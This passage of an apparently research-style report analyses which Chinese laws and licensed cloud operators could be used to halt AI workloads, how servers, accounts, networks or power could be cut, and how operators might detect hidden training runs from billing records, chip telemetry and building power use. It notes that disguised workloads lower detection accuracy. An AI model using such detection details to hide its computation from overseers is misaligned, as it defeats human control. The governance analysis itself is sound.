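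That promise implies that Alibaba receives the requests, which it presumably processes on its own servers. Alibaba could then stop answering them if a Chinese authority told it to. Features that run entirely on the phone could keep working.

Reports differ on how much data leaves the phone. In August, TechNode described code in a test version of iOS 27 indicating that the phone would process requests itself and send them neither to Apple nor to the local company providing a required security mechanism. Local processing may apply only to the basic features, with Qwen as an optional exception. The phone would download and update the security mechanism automatically.

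#### Apple's own models and servers

Apple has also trained its own model for China with Alibaba's support, according to The Standard's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*. Outside China, Apple runs larger models on its own servers when a task is too demanding for the phone. It is unclear whether Apple will do so on the mainland or which company would operate the servers there.

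BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* described an earlier plan for these server-based features to rely on Apple's iCloud partner. The same plan gave image recognition to the search company Baidu, but the version released to developers uses Qwen for it, so the server plan may have changed too. If GCBD does run the servers, it could receive an order to stop AI work as well as storage.

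#### The accidental launch of March 2026

Apple has already had to withdraw Apple Intelligence in mainland China once. It appeared on some iPhones there on 31 March 2026, before it had approval, because of what Apple called a software glitch. The option soon disappeared, and people who had downloaded the model lost access to it, City News Service reported. You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer, argued that the incident exposed Apple to administrative penalties, according to The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*.

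Apple was correcting its own mistake, and there is no sign that it was following an order. The episode is still good evidence that Apple can disable AI features remotely, even after a model is installed on the phone. GCBD had no reported role in the withdrawal.

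## Which company a Chinese order would be addressed to

An order to halt workloads would most likely go to the licensed operator: Sinnet or NWCD for AWS, 21Vianet for Azure and GCBD for iCloud. Several Chinese laws let officials stop online services, and most of them require companies that run networks or sell telecom services to comply. None of these laws expressly authorises a halt to computing, so officials would have to rely on powers written for content, data, network traffic or emergencies. Some of those powers would be better suited to an order addressed to a different recipient.

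### The powers and the companies they cover

The laws use different terms for the companies they regulate, and one company can fit several definitions. Sinnet, for example, is both a telecom operator and a network operator. A telecom operator is a company with a telecom licence. A network operator, the main term in the Cybersecurity Law, is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one.

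The table sets out the powers most relevant to a halt order. One million yuan was worth about $147,000 in April 2026.

| Law | Who may act | What they may order | Who must comply | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications Regulations (2016) | MIIT and its provincial branches | Suspension of a telecom business, or loss of its licence, for serious violations | Telecom operators | None separate, since the order is itself a penalty |
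| Licensing measures (2017), article 24 | MIIT and its provincial branches | Disconnection of illegal websites | Licensed companies that provide access services | Warning and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan |
| Cybersecurity Law, article 52 | CAC and other regulators | An end to the transmission of banned information | Network operators | Up to 10 million yuan, suspension of business or loss of licence |
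| Cybersecurity Law, articles 57 and 58 | Provincial or national regulators | Technical measures to contain a security incident or risk | Network operators | Up to 10 million yuan, depending on the harm |
| Cybersecurity Law, article 60 | State Council (China's cabinet) | Temporary limits on network communications in a region | Not specified | Not specified |
| Cybersecurity Law, article 30 | Police and state security | Technical support and assistance | Network operators | Unclear; up to 500,000 yuan before 2026 |
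| Data Security Law (2021) | Regulators, police and state security | Correction of risky data handling; access to data | Organisations that handle data | Up to 500,000 yuan for refusing access |
| Counter-Terrorism Law, article 19 | CAC, telecom regulators, police and state security | Closure of sites and an end to services linked to terrorist or extremist material | Mainly telecom operators and internet service providers | At least 200,000 yuan; detention of managers in serious cases |
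| Counter-Terrorism Law, article 61 | Counter-terrorism leadership bodies | Limits on internet use and equipment after an attack | Relevant departments and organisations | Usually up to 100,000 yuan |
| Emergency Response Law, articles 73 and 74 | The government leading the response | Limits on equipment, suspension of business, control of electricity | Organisations in the affected area | Order to comply, then further penalties if the consequences are serious |
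| Generative AI measures (2023) | CAC and other regulators | Correction, then suspension of an AI service | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | Suspension, plus penalties under other laws |

### Telecom licences

China Justice Observer's *Telecommunications Regulations of China (2016)* lists the 2016 version of the regulations as still valid. Article 61 requires telecom operators to stop transmitting banned content as soon as they discover it in their public information services, according to the translation in AppInChina's *中华人民共和国电信条例 (2016修订)* (2016). Banned content includes material that endangers national security, spreads rumours or promotes gambling or violence.

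MIIT can also suspend an operator's business if it seriously exceeds the scope of its licence, and revoke its licence for serious cases of banned content or network attacks. These penalties for breaking the rules give MIIT leverage over Sinnet, but they are not an obvious basis for ordering it to stop a customer's lawful AI training.

The regulations contain one emergency power, in article 63. In a major natural disaster or similar emergency, MIIT may, with State Council approval, use telecom facilities to keep important communications running. That might justify taking capacity away from ordinary customers, but only to maintain those communications.

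Operators are also not allowed to suspend service without a proper reason, and an operator that refuses to correct a violation can be fined up to 100,000 yuan. A licensed operator would therefore have good reason to ask officials for a written order before cutting off customers.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Administrative Measures on Telecommunications Business Permits* (2017) give the telecom regulator a more practical power, which is to require companies that provide access services to suspend or end access to illegal websites. These companies must also check customers' identities and connect their management systems to the regulator's. AWS treats Sinnet and NWCD as the providers responsible for website filings, so both almost certainly have these duties for the sites they host. The power to cut off websites would not stop a model in training, because there is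 no website to disconnect.

The fine for refusing is at most 30,000 yuan (about $4,400), which is trivial for a cloud company. It is worse to be on MIIT's public list of operators it has punished, which telecom carriers must consider when deciding whom to supply with network access. An operator that MIIT punishes repeatedly could find it hard to stay connected.

MIIT can also add special requirements to an individual company's licence in an appendix. It could in principle use an appendix to require Sinnet to stop workloads on request, even though no general law requires this. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

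### The Cybersecurity Law

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, a law firm's summary, explains that the amendments changed the penalties but not network operators' obligations. The amendments also renumbered many articles. The duty to help the police, for example, moved from article 28 to article 30, so the article numbers in older legal guides can be out of date.

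The law defines a network broadly, as a system of computers and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges and processes information. A cloud region clearly fits. But the powers the law grants are narrower than this definition, which makes it harder for an official to obtain a halt.

#### Stopping banned information

The *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out the main power over content in article 52. When the CAC or another regulator finds information that the law bans from publication or transmission, it must require network operators to stop transmitting the information, delete it and keep records.

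This would work against a chatbot that gives banned answers to the public, but poorly against a company that is training a model inside a data centre and publishing nothing.

A network operator that disobeys may first receive a warning and a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. If it still refuses or the case is serious, the fine rises to as much as 2 million yuan, and regulators may suspend its business, close its websites or apps, or revoke its licence. The maximum fine of 10 million yuan applies only when the consequences are exceptionally severe. Managers can also be fined up to 1 million yuan.

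According to the law firm Haynes Boone, officials have a new emergency power to close websites and apps after severe consequences, such as a massive data leak. The firm advises companies to plan for orders that interrupt their services. Because closure is a penalty, officials would direct it at whoever broke the law. If a customer's app had leaked the data, the decision would name the customer, and the cloud operator would be involved only if the customer failed to close the app.

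#### Security incidents

Articles 57 and 58 would be easier to apply to computing. After a cybersecurity incident, the authorities must require network operators to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" to remove the danger and stop the harm from spreading. Provincial or national regulators that find a significant security risk may also summon the head of a network operator and require changes, even if no incident has happened.

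If an AI agent on a rented server in Beijing began breaking into other companies' systems, shutting down the server would be an obvious technical measure, and Sinnet would be an obvious company to ask. But article 57 requires a real incident, and article 58 requires a significant risk to a network. An official who simply thought a model was too powerful would have to argue that the model itself was a security risk.

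Sinnet might already be in contact with the authorities in such a case, because rules that took effect in November 2025 require network operators to report cybersecurity incidents. According to the CAC's questions and answers on the rules, these include harm from human actions, attacks, and faults in software or hardware. The duty covers companies that build or run networks in China or provide services through them, so the customer might also have to report the incident.

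#### Regional limits and help for the police

Article 60 allows temporary restrictions on network communications in specified regions, to protect national security and public order or to respond to a major incident. Only the State Council can approve them. The article does not specify who must carry them out, but the state carriers are the natural choice because they own the main networks. Cutting a region's communications would isolate its servers, but the servers could keep computing.

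Under article 30, network operators must give the police and state security agencies technical support for lawful work on national security and criminal investigations. Officials could use this to make Sinnet identify a suspect's servers or explain how to stop those servers. The article is a weaker basis for the halt itself, because it requires operators to help only with activities that are already lawful.

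Before 2026, a company that refused this help risked a fine of up to 500,000 yuan. CSET's translation of the amended law contains no matching penalty. It seems more likely that the translation left it out than that the legislature dropped it, since the amendments were not meant to relax operators' duties.

### The Data Security Law

The Data Security Law, which took effect in September 2021, applies to anyone who handles data, which includes storing, using, processing and transmitting it. Regulators that find a significant risk can summon the organisation responsible and require it to correct the problem. They can also suspend a company's business for serious failures to protect data. Police and state security agencies can demand data for national security or criminal cases.

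Training or running an AI model involves processing data, so a regulator could argue that stopping the computation was the correction needed, particularly if a company was training a model on illegally obtained data. This would stretch a law meant to protect data, and the argument would be weak if the data was lawful and secure.

The customer would usually be the better recipient of an order under this law, because it chooses which data to use and why. The cloud operator stores and processes the data on the customer's behalf and has its own security duties, but it may not know what the files contain.

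The State Council added more detailed rules in its Network Data Security Management Regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2025. They apply to the handling of network data in China and require stronger protection for data that could do more harm if leaked or misused. They again focus on the data rather than on how much computing a customer does.

### The Counter-Terrorism Law

China's Counterterrorism Law contains some of the clearest wording on stopping a service. Under article 19, as translated by AppInChina (2018), regulators and the police must order the relevant organisations to delete terrorist or extremist information, shut down the sites involved and "cease the related services". The recipients must obey immediately. NPC Observer, which tracks Chinese legislation, lists the 2018 version as current on its page *Counterterrorism Law of the People's Republic of China*.

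The specific penalties for disobeying apply to telecom operators and internet service providers. Fines start at 200,000 yuan. In serious cases they exceed 500,000 yuan, with no stated maximum, and the authorities may detain the managers responsible for 5 to 15 days. An executive at Sinnet or 21Vianet might fear detention more than a fine on the company.

These powers depend on a link to terrorism or extremism. Chinese authorities interpret both terms broadly, but would still find them hard to apply to an ordinary company's AI work.

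Article 61 covers the aftermath of a terrorist attack. The body leading the response may restrict the internet in a specific area, prohibit the use of equipment, or suspend business activities that could worsen the harm. Internet controls need approval from a provincial or national counter-terrorism body, while a city-level body can restrict equipment. The authorities must state the duration and area of these measures and announce them publicly, so this article could not support a secret halt.

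### The Emergency Response Law

The *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2024) took effect on 1 November 2024 and applies to natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and public security incidents. The list does not include serious AI failures, but one might count as an accident or a public security incident if it caused sudden and serious harm.

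Wei (2024) compared the drafts with the final text, which gives governments different powers for different emergencies:

- After a natural disaster, accident or public health emergency, article 73 allows them to restrict the use of equipment and facilities and suspend business activities that could increase the harm.
- After a public security incident, article 74 allows them to control buildings, equipment and the supply of electricity and water in a specific area.
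- If an emergency seriously disrupts the national economy, article 75 lets the State Council, or a department it authorises, take whatever protective or control measures are necessary.

"Equipment and facilities" easily includes servers, and a government that controls the electricity supply can stop all of them. Officials would need a real emergency, but they would not have to show that anyone had published banned content or mishandled data. The law also requires their response to be proportionate to the danger. If several responses would work, they must choose the one that does the least harm to people's rights.

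County governments normally respond first to emergencies, and higher levels take over if the county cannot cope. If a battery fire spread through a data centre in Ningxia, the order to shut down the site could therefore come from a local official who had never dealt with cloud regulation.

Every organisation in the affected area must obey the government's emergency orders, whether it is a licensed operator, a landlord or a foreign company's subsidiary. The law also allows governments to requisition equipment, with compensation. Officials who took over a cluster of servers for emergency work could presumably stop whatever customers were running on it.

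### The generative AI measures

The CAC and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI in 2023. They apply to companies that use the technology to offer text, images or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a software interface that other companies' products use. Providers must stop their systems from generating illegal content and correct the model. Regulators can order a provider to suspend the service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious.

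This power is aimed directly at AI companies, so the customer that runs the chatbot would receive the order. Sinnet requires users of its model catalogue to agree that Sinnet is not itself a generative AI provider. If the CAC accepted that, it would have to rely on another law to make Sinnet act.

The measures do not cover a company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public. Officials could use them to stop a popular chatbot but not a private training run, even one for a far more powerful model. To stop the training run, they would have to use the cybersecurity or data rules.

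### How far officials would have to stretch these powers

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to building more computing power for AI, and the generative AI measures encourage companies to share it. Neither provision gives officials the power to stop computing.

How far an official would have to stretch the law depends on the workload. A chatbot that spreads banned political material is easy to stop because the content rules were written for such cases. An AI agent that attacks other computers falls under the rules on security incidents. The hardest case is a company quietly and lawfully training a large model. Without an emergency, an official would have to argue that the training endangered network security or that the company was mishandling data.

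A weak legal basis might not matter much in practice. The AWS contracts allow Sinnet and NWCD to end a customer's service at the "request" of an authority, and GCBD's terms for iCloud are similar. MIIT can use licensing decisions or punishments against a licensed operator that refuses. The operator can ask for an administrative review or sue, but would have little to gain from fighting over one customer.

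The risk would be greater if officials wanted to impose a lasting ban or halt many customers' workloads at once. Such an order would affect companies with the money and motive to object, and a vague request would leave the operator unsure which customers to cut off. The State Council could solve the problem by issuing a new rule.

### Why the licensed operator comes first

The licensed operator is a telecom operator, a network operator and an internet service provider, so almost every power in the table covers it. No other company involved in these clouds fits so many of the categories, and the operator also holds a licence that it could lose.

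An official who knew nothing about the arrangement could work out whom to contact from the licensed company's website. Licensed companies must display their licence number on their home page and at their main offices, and Sinnet identifies itself in its privacy policy as the operator of the AWS Beijing region (Sinnet, 2024).

The authorities approached Sinnet during the 2017 VPN campaign, and 21Vianet warns that it will suspend websites without a police registration. Both examples concern internet access, but they show officials already rely on the operators to enforce rules against customers.

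It is unclear whether Shanghai Blue Cloud, 21Vianet's Azure operator, or its parent holds the licence. Under the licensing measures, a licence holder may, with approval, authorise a company in which it owns at least 51% to run the service, and the regulator then names that company on the licence. Blue Cloud's parent owns all of it, so Blue Cloud could lawfully run Azure on the parent's licence, and MIIT would then have both names on file.

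The instruction could come from Beijing or from the province. When a company has a national licence, the provincial communications administration supervises its local business and reports to MIIT. Provincial officials might therefore make the first call about a problem in one data centre, while MIIT would be more likely to handle an order affecting several provinces.

### When officials might choose another company

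#### The customer

If officials wanted to stop one well-known AI service, they would probably prefer to send the order to the cloud customer that runs it. That company knows where every part of the service is hosted. It may use servers at AWS, Alibaba and its own data centre, and a single order could cover all three, whereas Sinnet could stop only the part in Beijing.

An order to the customer also does less damage, because the customer can save its work, warn its users and shut down only the model that worries the regulator. The generative AI measures and the Data Security Law both favour addressing the order to the customer.

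Addressing the order to the customer works badly when officials need secrecy or speed, or do not trust the customer. A company under criminal investigation could delete evidence or move its model elsewhere before complying. A foreign customer might have nobody in China with the authority to act. In these cases the police would do better to approach the licensed operator without telling the customer.

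The operator can also help officials reach the customer. When a company opens an AWS account in Beijing, Sinnet collects the name, contact details and identity number of the person responsible for the company's network security. Sinnet's privacy policy allows it to share personal information at the authorities' request, so the police could get that person's telephone number and order the company to stop the workload. They could also order both the company and Sinnet to stop it, relying on Sinnet if the company did not comply.

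#### The technology provider's Chinese subsidiary

Amazon Connect Technology Services (Beijing), Sinnet's technology provider, is subject to Chinese law because it is a Chinese company. It is less clear whether it is a network operator. It does not sell the service to customers and, as far as outsiders know, does not own the network. But if its engineers have administrative control over parts of the system, a regulator could argue that it is one of the network's managers.

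The Cybersecurity Law also has rules for suppliers of network products, which seem to fit Amazon's subsidiary better. Article 24 requires suppliers to fix security flaws, report them and continue security maintenance for the agreed period. If a flaw in Amazon's software were causing harm, regulators could directly demand that the subsidiary fix it. The article does not require a supplier to cut off service to its customers' customers.

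Officials would have most reason to contact the subsidiary if Sinnet said it could not carry out an order without Amazon's help. That could happen if officials wanted to remove one AI product from the catalogue and keep everything else running. Even then, they could leave the order with Sinnet and tell it to get the help it needed, which would keep legal responsibility with Sinnet and avoid a direct confrontation with an American company.

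The same reasoning applies to Microsoft's companies in China. Apple is the exception because it would itself receive orders about Apple Accounts and the App Store.

The parent companies in the United States are much less likely to receive the order. Chinese law does make organisations abroad legally liable for endangering China's cybersecurity, and in severe cases allows their assets to be frozen. But that power is for punishing attacks and similar harm from outside the country. It would make little sense to use it to stop a server in Beijing that a Chinese company operates.

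#### The data-centre landlord

A landlord that provides only a building, electricity and cooling is not a telecom operator. It is probably not a network operator either, unless it also owns some of the servers or network equipment. Most of the powers in the table would therefore not apply to it.

An order under the Emergency Response Law would not be addressed to the data center's landlord. Officials could order the landlord to cut the power if there were a fire, or if the licensed operator refused to act and they wanted the whole site off. The landlord controls circuits and doors but has no access to accounts, so it could not single out one customer and would be a poor choice for anything short of shutting down a building or a section of one.

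China Telecom supplied the servers for iCloud in 2018, which made it a hosting company and not just a landlord. Because it owned a network that stored the data, it would have counted as a network operator and could have received an order under the Cybersecurity Law.

#### The state telecom carriers

China's main carriers, such as China Telecom, connect data centres to the internet. The state must own at least 51% of any company that holds a basic telecom licence, so it has influence over the carriers as an owner as well as a regulator.

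The carriers would be the best recipients for an order to isolate a region or block a cloud's foreign connections. They could also act if a licensed operator defied the authorities. MIIT could revoke the operator's licence, and the carriers would then have to cut off its network access, because the licensing measures prohibit them from providing access to unlicensed telecom businesses. This is slower and far more disruptive than suspending one account, since every customer of that operator would lose service.

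Disconnection would stop a public chatbot almost at once, but a training run might continue for days if the data it needed was already on the servers.

### If a foreign-owned company held the licence

These laws place duties on whichever company holds the licence or operates the network, regardless of who owns it. If an Amazon subsidiary ran a cloud under the pilot scheme, it would be both the telecom operator and the network operator, so a halt order would go to it directly. This is an inference, since no foreign-owned cloud is known to have received such an order.

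The recipient would still be a company registered in China. MIIT would send the order to the company's offices in Beijing or Shanghai and would not need the parent's agreement. MIIT already licenses foreign-invested telecom companies itself, even when a provincial branch would license a Chinese company in a similar business. It would therefore know the subsidiary well and could threaten to withdraw approval.

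The main change would be for Amazon. In 2017, it could respond to questions about VPNs by saying that Sinnet was responsible for its customers. With its own licence, Amazon would have no Chinese partner to take that responsibility. Its local managers would have to carry out the order, and they could face the fines and, under the Counter-Terrorism Law, the detention that now threaten Sinnet's executives. Foreign citizens working in China would not be exempt in an emergency, because the revised law requires them to obey the government's orders too.

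Under this arrangement, one group of companies would have the legal duty, the customer accounts and the engineers who understand the software, so nobody could delay a Chinese order by blaming a partner. But Chinese officials would lose an intermediary in China whose business depends entirely on their goodwill. They might expect more resistance from a subsidiary whose parent had to consider its reputation and legal duties in other countries.

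A foreign-owned licence holder would probably operate alongside the present operators at first, because the pilot covers only four places. If Amazon opened its own region in Shanghai and left Beijing to Sinnet and Ningxia to NWCD, an authority that wanted to stop all AWS workloads on the mainland would have to send separate orders to Sinnet, NWCD and Amazon's subsidiary.

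## How a halt would be carried out, and who controls each step

Once a licensed operator received an order, its staff could suspend the customer's account, shut down particular servers, block network traffic or turn off the power. Sinnet, NWCD and 21Vianet can almost certainly suspend a customer without help from Amazon or Microsoft. They are more likely to need the foreign company's engineers to withdraw a single product or restart a region after a shutdown. Choosing the right servers may be harder than stopping them, because the operator would need to know what each one is running.

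The best evidence of what the operators should be able to do is a circular on customer data. MIIT, the telecom ministry, issued it on 13 January 2025, according to China Law & Practice's *Circular on Strengthening the Protection of the Security of Customer Data* (2025). MIIT's implementing guidelines divide data centre services into server hosting, data storage and data computing, which includes model training. Under the guidelines, a company that sells computing power should monitor its use in real time and respond promptly to abnormal use, for example by reallocating computing power or disabling the resources.

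The guidelines, which are about data security, show that MIIT expects a company such as Sinnet to be able to stop a customer's computing. They do not define abnormal use or give officials any new power to order a halt.

### Five layers at which work can be stopped

No company involved is known to have published its procedure for carrying out a government order to halt workloads, so most of the table is inferred from how cloud services generally work.

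| Layer | Smallest target | What would probably be lost | Could the licensed operator act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer account | One account | Access to everything in the account | Almost certainly |
| Control plane | One customer's permissions, or one product | The ability to start, change or replace servers | Probably for one customer; perhaps not for a product |
| Individual server | One server | Unsaved work in its memory | Probably |
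| Network connection | One internet address | Contact with users and other systems | Probably |
| Power supply | A rack or a room | Unsaved work of every customer there | Yes, if it controls the electrical equipment |

#### The customer account

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud companies could help governments regulate AI, judged it "highly feasible" for a provider to cut off a customer, because providers control their hardware physically and through software, and already use this power widely. Many of the providers the study had in mind run their own software, whereas Sinnet runs Amazon's, but Sinnet must already be able to suspend customers who do not pay.

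Suspension can target a single customer, but it cuts off access to everything in that customer's account. A company that keeps an AI model and its payroll database in the same account would lose access to both. The AWS contracts do not specify whether servers already running would stop, so Sinnet might have to shut them down separately.

This is the only layer that suits an order against one iCloud user, who rents no servers.

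#### The control plane

An operator could revoke one customer's access to the control plane. The customer's existing servers would keep working until something failed, but the customer could not replace them.

Staff would do better to stop the servers and then prevent the customer from restarting them. They normally shut down individual servers through the control plane, so if they disabled it for the whole region first, they would lose their main tool for the rest of the job.

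An operator should be able to change one customer's permissions alone, since this is routine administration. Withdrawing a product from every customer is riskier. Other products may depend on it, so Sinnet could cause failures elsewhere if it acted without Amazon's advice. The same applies to Azure, and it is unclear on what terms 21Vianet gives Microsoft's engineers access.

#### The individual server

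Stopping a virtual server is much like turning off a computer. The contents of its working memory disappear, but files on separate storage normally survive, and someone can restart the server later. Deleting the server may remove its disks too.

An operator has good reason to stop servers without deleting them. Under MIIT's guidelines, the operator may not destroy customers' data without their permission unless another law provides otherwise. Officials might also want to keep the data as evidence, or lift the order later.

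How much a customer loses in a halt depends on what it is running. A company using a finished model to answer questions loses only the answers in progress. A training run holds its latest progress in the memory of many machines, and developers periodically save copies called checkpoints. If the last checkpoint is two hours old, the customer loses two hours of work on every machine. A warning would give the customer time to save its progress, but the authorities could not give one if they wanted the halt to be a surprise.

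The machines in a training run also exchange results constantly, so stopping some of them would often interrupt the whole run, at least temporarily, even if the operator had not found the rest.

Heim and colleagues mention milder measures, such as turning off only the workload that causes concern or reducing the customer's computing power. Either would let the customer's other work continue.

Sinnet, NWCD and 21Vianet can probably stop individual servers themselves, because machines in a large cloud break down constantly and staff have to take them out of service. This is an inference from practical need, and they may not be able to do it without the technology provider's help.

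#### The network connection

An operator could block one internet address, all of one customer's connections or all traffic in and out of a building. White & Case lists equipment and technology to run the data centre among the requirements for an IDC licence, and the switches and routers must have a network access permit. The licensed operator should therefore control the switches and routers, even if it leases them.

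Blocking traffic is easy to reverse and erases nothing on the servers. It works well against a public chatbot but poorly against a large training run, which Heim and colleagues expected to exchange little data with the internet.

Cutting the connections between the servers would be much more effective, because a training run cannot continue if its machines cannot exchange results. Only someone who controls the network inside the data centre could do this. China Telecom could disconnect the building from the internet, but normally could not disconnect one customer's servers from each other.

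#### The power supply

Turning off the electricity stops every kind of workload, but cutting the grid supply is not enough, because data centres have batteries and generators for when the grid fails. Someone on site would have to shut those down too. MIIT's guidelines call for duplicate water and electricity systems and for staff on duty at all hours in centres that host servers.

That person might work for a landlord. In a February 2020 guide, Han Kun explained that MIIT allowed companies with national licences to use leased machine rooms, including the batteries, generators, cooling and racks. For provincial licences, Shanghai required the operator to own the machine room but allowed it to lease the generators and cooling equipment.

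AWS's two mainland regions have three Availability Zones each, so a complete shutdown would mean cutting power to at least six separate groups of data centres. Every customer in those buildings would lose unsaved work, and a sudden cut could also damage files that the servers were writing.

An operator with access to the electrical equipment could do all this without the technology provider. It might still need Amazon or Microsoft to restore the region, because thousands of connected systems would have to restart in a workable sequence and some would probably fail. Officials who expected to lift the order within days would have a strong reason to choose a more careful method.

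### How far the China regions are cut off from the global clouds

The separate accounts are only one of the divisions between the Chinese regions and the rest of Amazon's cloud. AWS describes several others in a guide for new customers that it updated in February 2025:

- Sinnet and NWCD charge customers in yuan and process the bills themselves.
- Customers manage their servers through a separate website, and software connects to addresses ending in amazonaws.com.cn.
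- The name of every server or storage volume contains the code "aws-cn".
- Neither region connects directly to the private network, or backbone, that links Amazon's regions elsewhere.

Companies that want a private link between their servers in China and those abroad can lease one directly from China Mobile, China Telecom or China Unicom. The carriers could therefore cut such a link without involving Amazon or Sinnet.

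The Chinese Azure, which Microsoft calls a "physically separated instance", is cut off in much the same way.

The separation would keep a halt from spreading to a multinational's servers abroad, and the company's staff could not use a global login to restart its servers in China.

#### Software updates and remote support

These arrangements concern customers, and much less is public about the engineers who maintain the software. Amazon keeps adding products to both Chinese regions, so someone must install its software there. Sinnet's staff may install what Amazon sends them, or Amazon's engineers may install it themselves, in China or from abroad.

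AWS describes its role only in general terms. It says it helps Sinnet and NWCD keep the underlying platform up to Chinese and international standards, and that its China team works with colleagues worldwide to advise customers. These descriptions do not establish whether an engineer in Seattle can log in to a machine in Beijing. The lack of a backbone connection does not rule this out, because an engineer could connect over the internet or a leased line.

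MIIT's guidelines give the operator reasons to keep such access under its own control. Before an upgrade or maintenance that could seriously endanger customers' data, the operator should tell the affected customers the scope, timing and risks and get their authorisation. If it uses an outside supplier's equipment or services to process the data, it must set out each company's security duties. An operator that followed these rules would have to know when Amazon's engineers were making a risky change, but it is uncertain whether the operator could keep them out.

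Public information therefore doesn't show who holds the most powerful administrative permissions in these regions. If only Sinnet's staff hold them, Sinnet can carry out almost any halt by itself. If Amazon's engineers share them or have kept some for themselves, Sinnet can still suspend accounts and disconnect machines but may need help with anything more complicated.

### The regulator's monitoring system

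MIIT's licensing measures require holders of an internet data centre (IDC) licence to connect their management systems to the regulator's. The idea dates back to at least 2011. A sales catalogue entry, *YDN2248-2011 English PDF*, lists a Chinese technical standard from that year for an IDC's "information security management system".

It is unclear what instructions the current system carries, or whether any of them can stop a server. The rules on website filings and illegal websites suggest that the system mainly helps officials trace and block sites, and an operator needs only a site's name and internet address to do that.

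An instruction to stop a training run would have to identify the customer's account or the machines running it. To stop the run automatically, the regulator's system would also need a connection to the control plane and permission to send it commands. Amazon and Microsoft use different control planes, so the regulator's system would need a separate connection to each. Neither connection is publicly known to exist.

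LexisNexis' *MIIT to Enhance Customer Data Security Protection of Internet Data Center* (2025) identifies seven basic requirements in the January 2025 circular, including a clear division of responsibility for security. Under the guidelines, the operator monitors how customers use computing power and disables resources itself. It must report to the telecom regulator if it causes a data security incident, but the provisions on computing do not require it to let officials disable resources remotely.

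Officials would therefore most likely send Sinnet or 21Vianet a written order or telephone the company's staff, who would then stop the servers. This would be slower than an automatic command, but the staff could ask which account the officials meant before shutting anything down.

Foreign-owned companies in the pilot scheme may also have to deal with a platform for managing Shanghai's telecom pilot. Pudong's procurement centre published a tender for the platform in October 2025, with a budget of 59 million yuan (about $8.7 million) for software, equipment and installation. It is unclear whether officials will be able to send orders through it.

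### Finding the AI workloads

An order to stop "all AI training" names nobody, so the operator has to work out which of its customers are training models.

Heim and colleagues thought a provider could not pick out a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. For broader categories, such as large-scale training, they expected the provider's ordinary records to be enough. They sorted these records by how much they reveal:

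- Billing records show which machines a customer rents and for how long. Every provider has them, and customers can hardly falsify them.
- Measurements of a group of machines include their power use and the traffic between them. Providers already collect these to keep the service healthy.
- Measurements of a single machine include how busy its AI chips and their memory are. Some providers collect these.
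- Code, training data and model settings would reveal most, but providers normally cannot keep or inspect them.

The researchers relied partly on interviews with six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They did not report specifically on Sinnet, NWCD or 21Vianet. However, the Chinese operators probably have comparable records, because under MIIT's guidelines they should be monitoring the use of computing power in real time.

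#### Counting chips

The simplest approach, which Heim and colleagues call "compute accounting", is to count how many AI chips each customer has rented and for how many hours. This gives an upper limit on the size of any training run, since a customer cannot have used more computing power than it rented.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a related proposal by Egan and Heim, in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. Providers do not need to see any code or data to do this.

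Officials could make their order much easier to carry out by setting a threshold, such as telling Sinnet to suspend every customer renting more than 1,000 AI chips. Sinnet could draw up the list from its bills. The list would include some companies that do no AI work, but Sinnet would not have to guess which customers the order covered.

#### Recognising training from the way chips behave

More recent research suggests that operators could identify training workloads more precisely. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine measurements every second from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs of training, finished models and other programs such as scientific simulations, their software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, without seeing any code or data.

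That is better than the 95% that Heim and colleagues cited from earlier research, which they warned might be too inaccurate for a real cloud. But even a small error rate matters when most chips aren't being used for training. Suppose customers are using 500 of a region's 10,000 AI chips for training. At the error rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, the software would correctly flag about 495 of the 500, but it would also flag about 290 of the other 9,500. More than a third of the chips on the operator's list would be there by mistake.

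There are other reasons to expect worse results in Amazon's Chinese regions. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest of the workloads the researchers had disguised. They also did not test the A10G, apparently the newest AI chip AWS has announced for both regions. Their software generally worked well when they moved it from one data centre chip to another, so it might also recognise training on an A10G. Sinnet would have to test that before relying on it.

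The test also has a narrower scope than an order against all AI. Such an order would cover running finished models as well as training new ones, and some finished models run on ordinary processors, which Rahman and Tajdari did not examine.

#### Looking from outside or inside

A regulator that did not trust the operator's records might measure the whole building's power use to check for AI training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) sets out a method based on a model in which training adds a regular rhythm to the building's power use, while running finished models does not. The model assumes that the power equipment between the chips and the meter does not alter this rhythm, which may not be true of every building.

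Total power use is less informative. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, climate simulations and financial modelling can also draw a lot of power for a long time. Even a reliable measurement for a whole building would not identify the customer, so officials would still need the operator's records to decide which servers to stop.

Inspecting the machines might settle doubtful cases. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, change repeatedly during training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates detecting these changes in memory as moderately feasible, within about three years. It rates a program's numerical precision as a weaker clue, because training a model and running a finished one can use the same number formats.

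Inspecting memory would also mean handling customers' data, which MIIT's guidelines forbid operators from doing without the customer's authorisation, unless other laws provide for it. The AWS contracts allow Sinnet and NWCD to look at content when the authorities request it, so an official order might remove this obstacle. Examining thousands of servers this way would still be slow.

An operator would probably start by using bills and usage records to narrow the list of customers, then ask those remaining what they were doing. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar combination of automatic checks, customers' own declarations and follow-up investigations. Sinnet and NWCD could also ask for the official filings that public generative AI services need. These steps take time, so officials could not have every training run stopped within an hour without many other customers losing their servers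 too.

### A worked example

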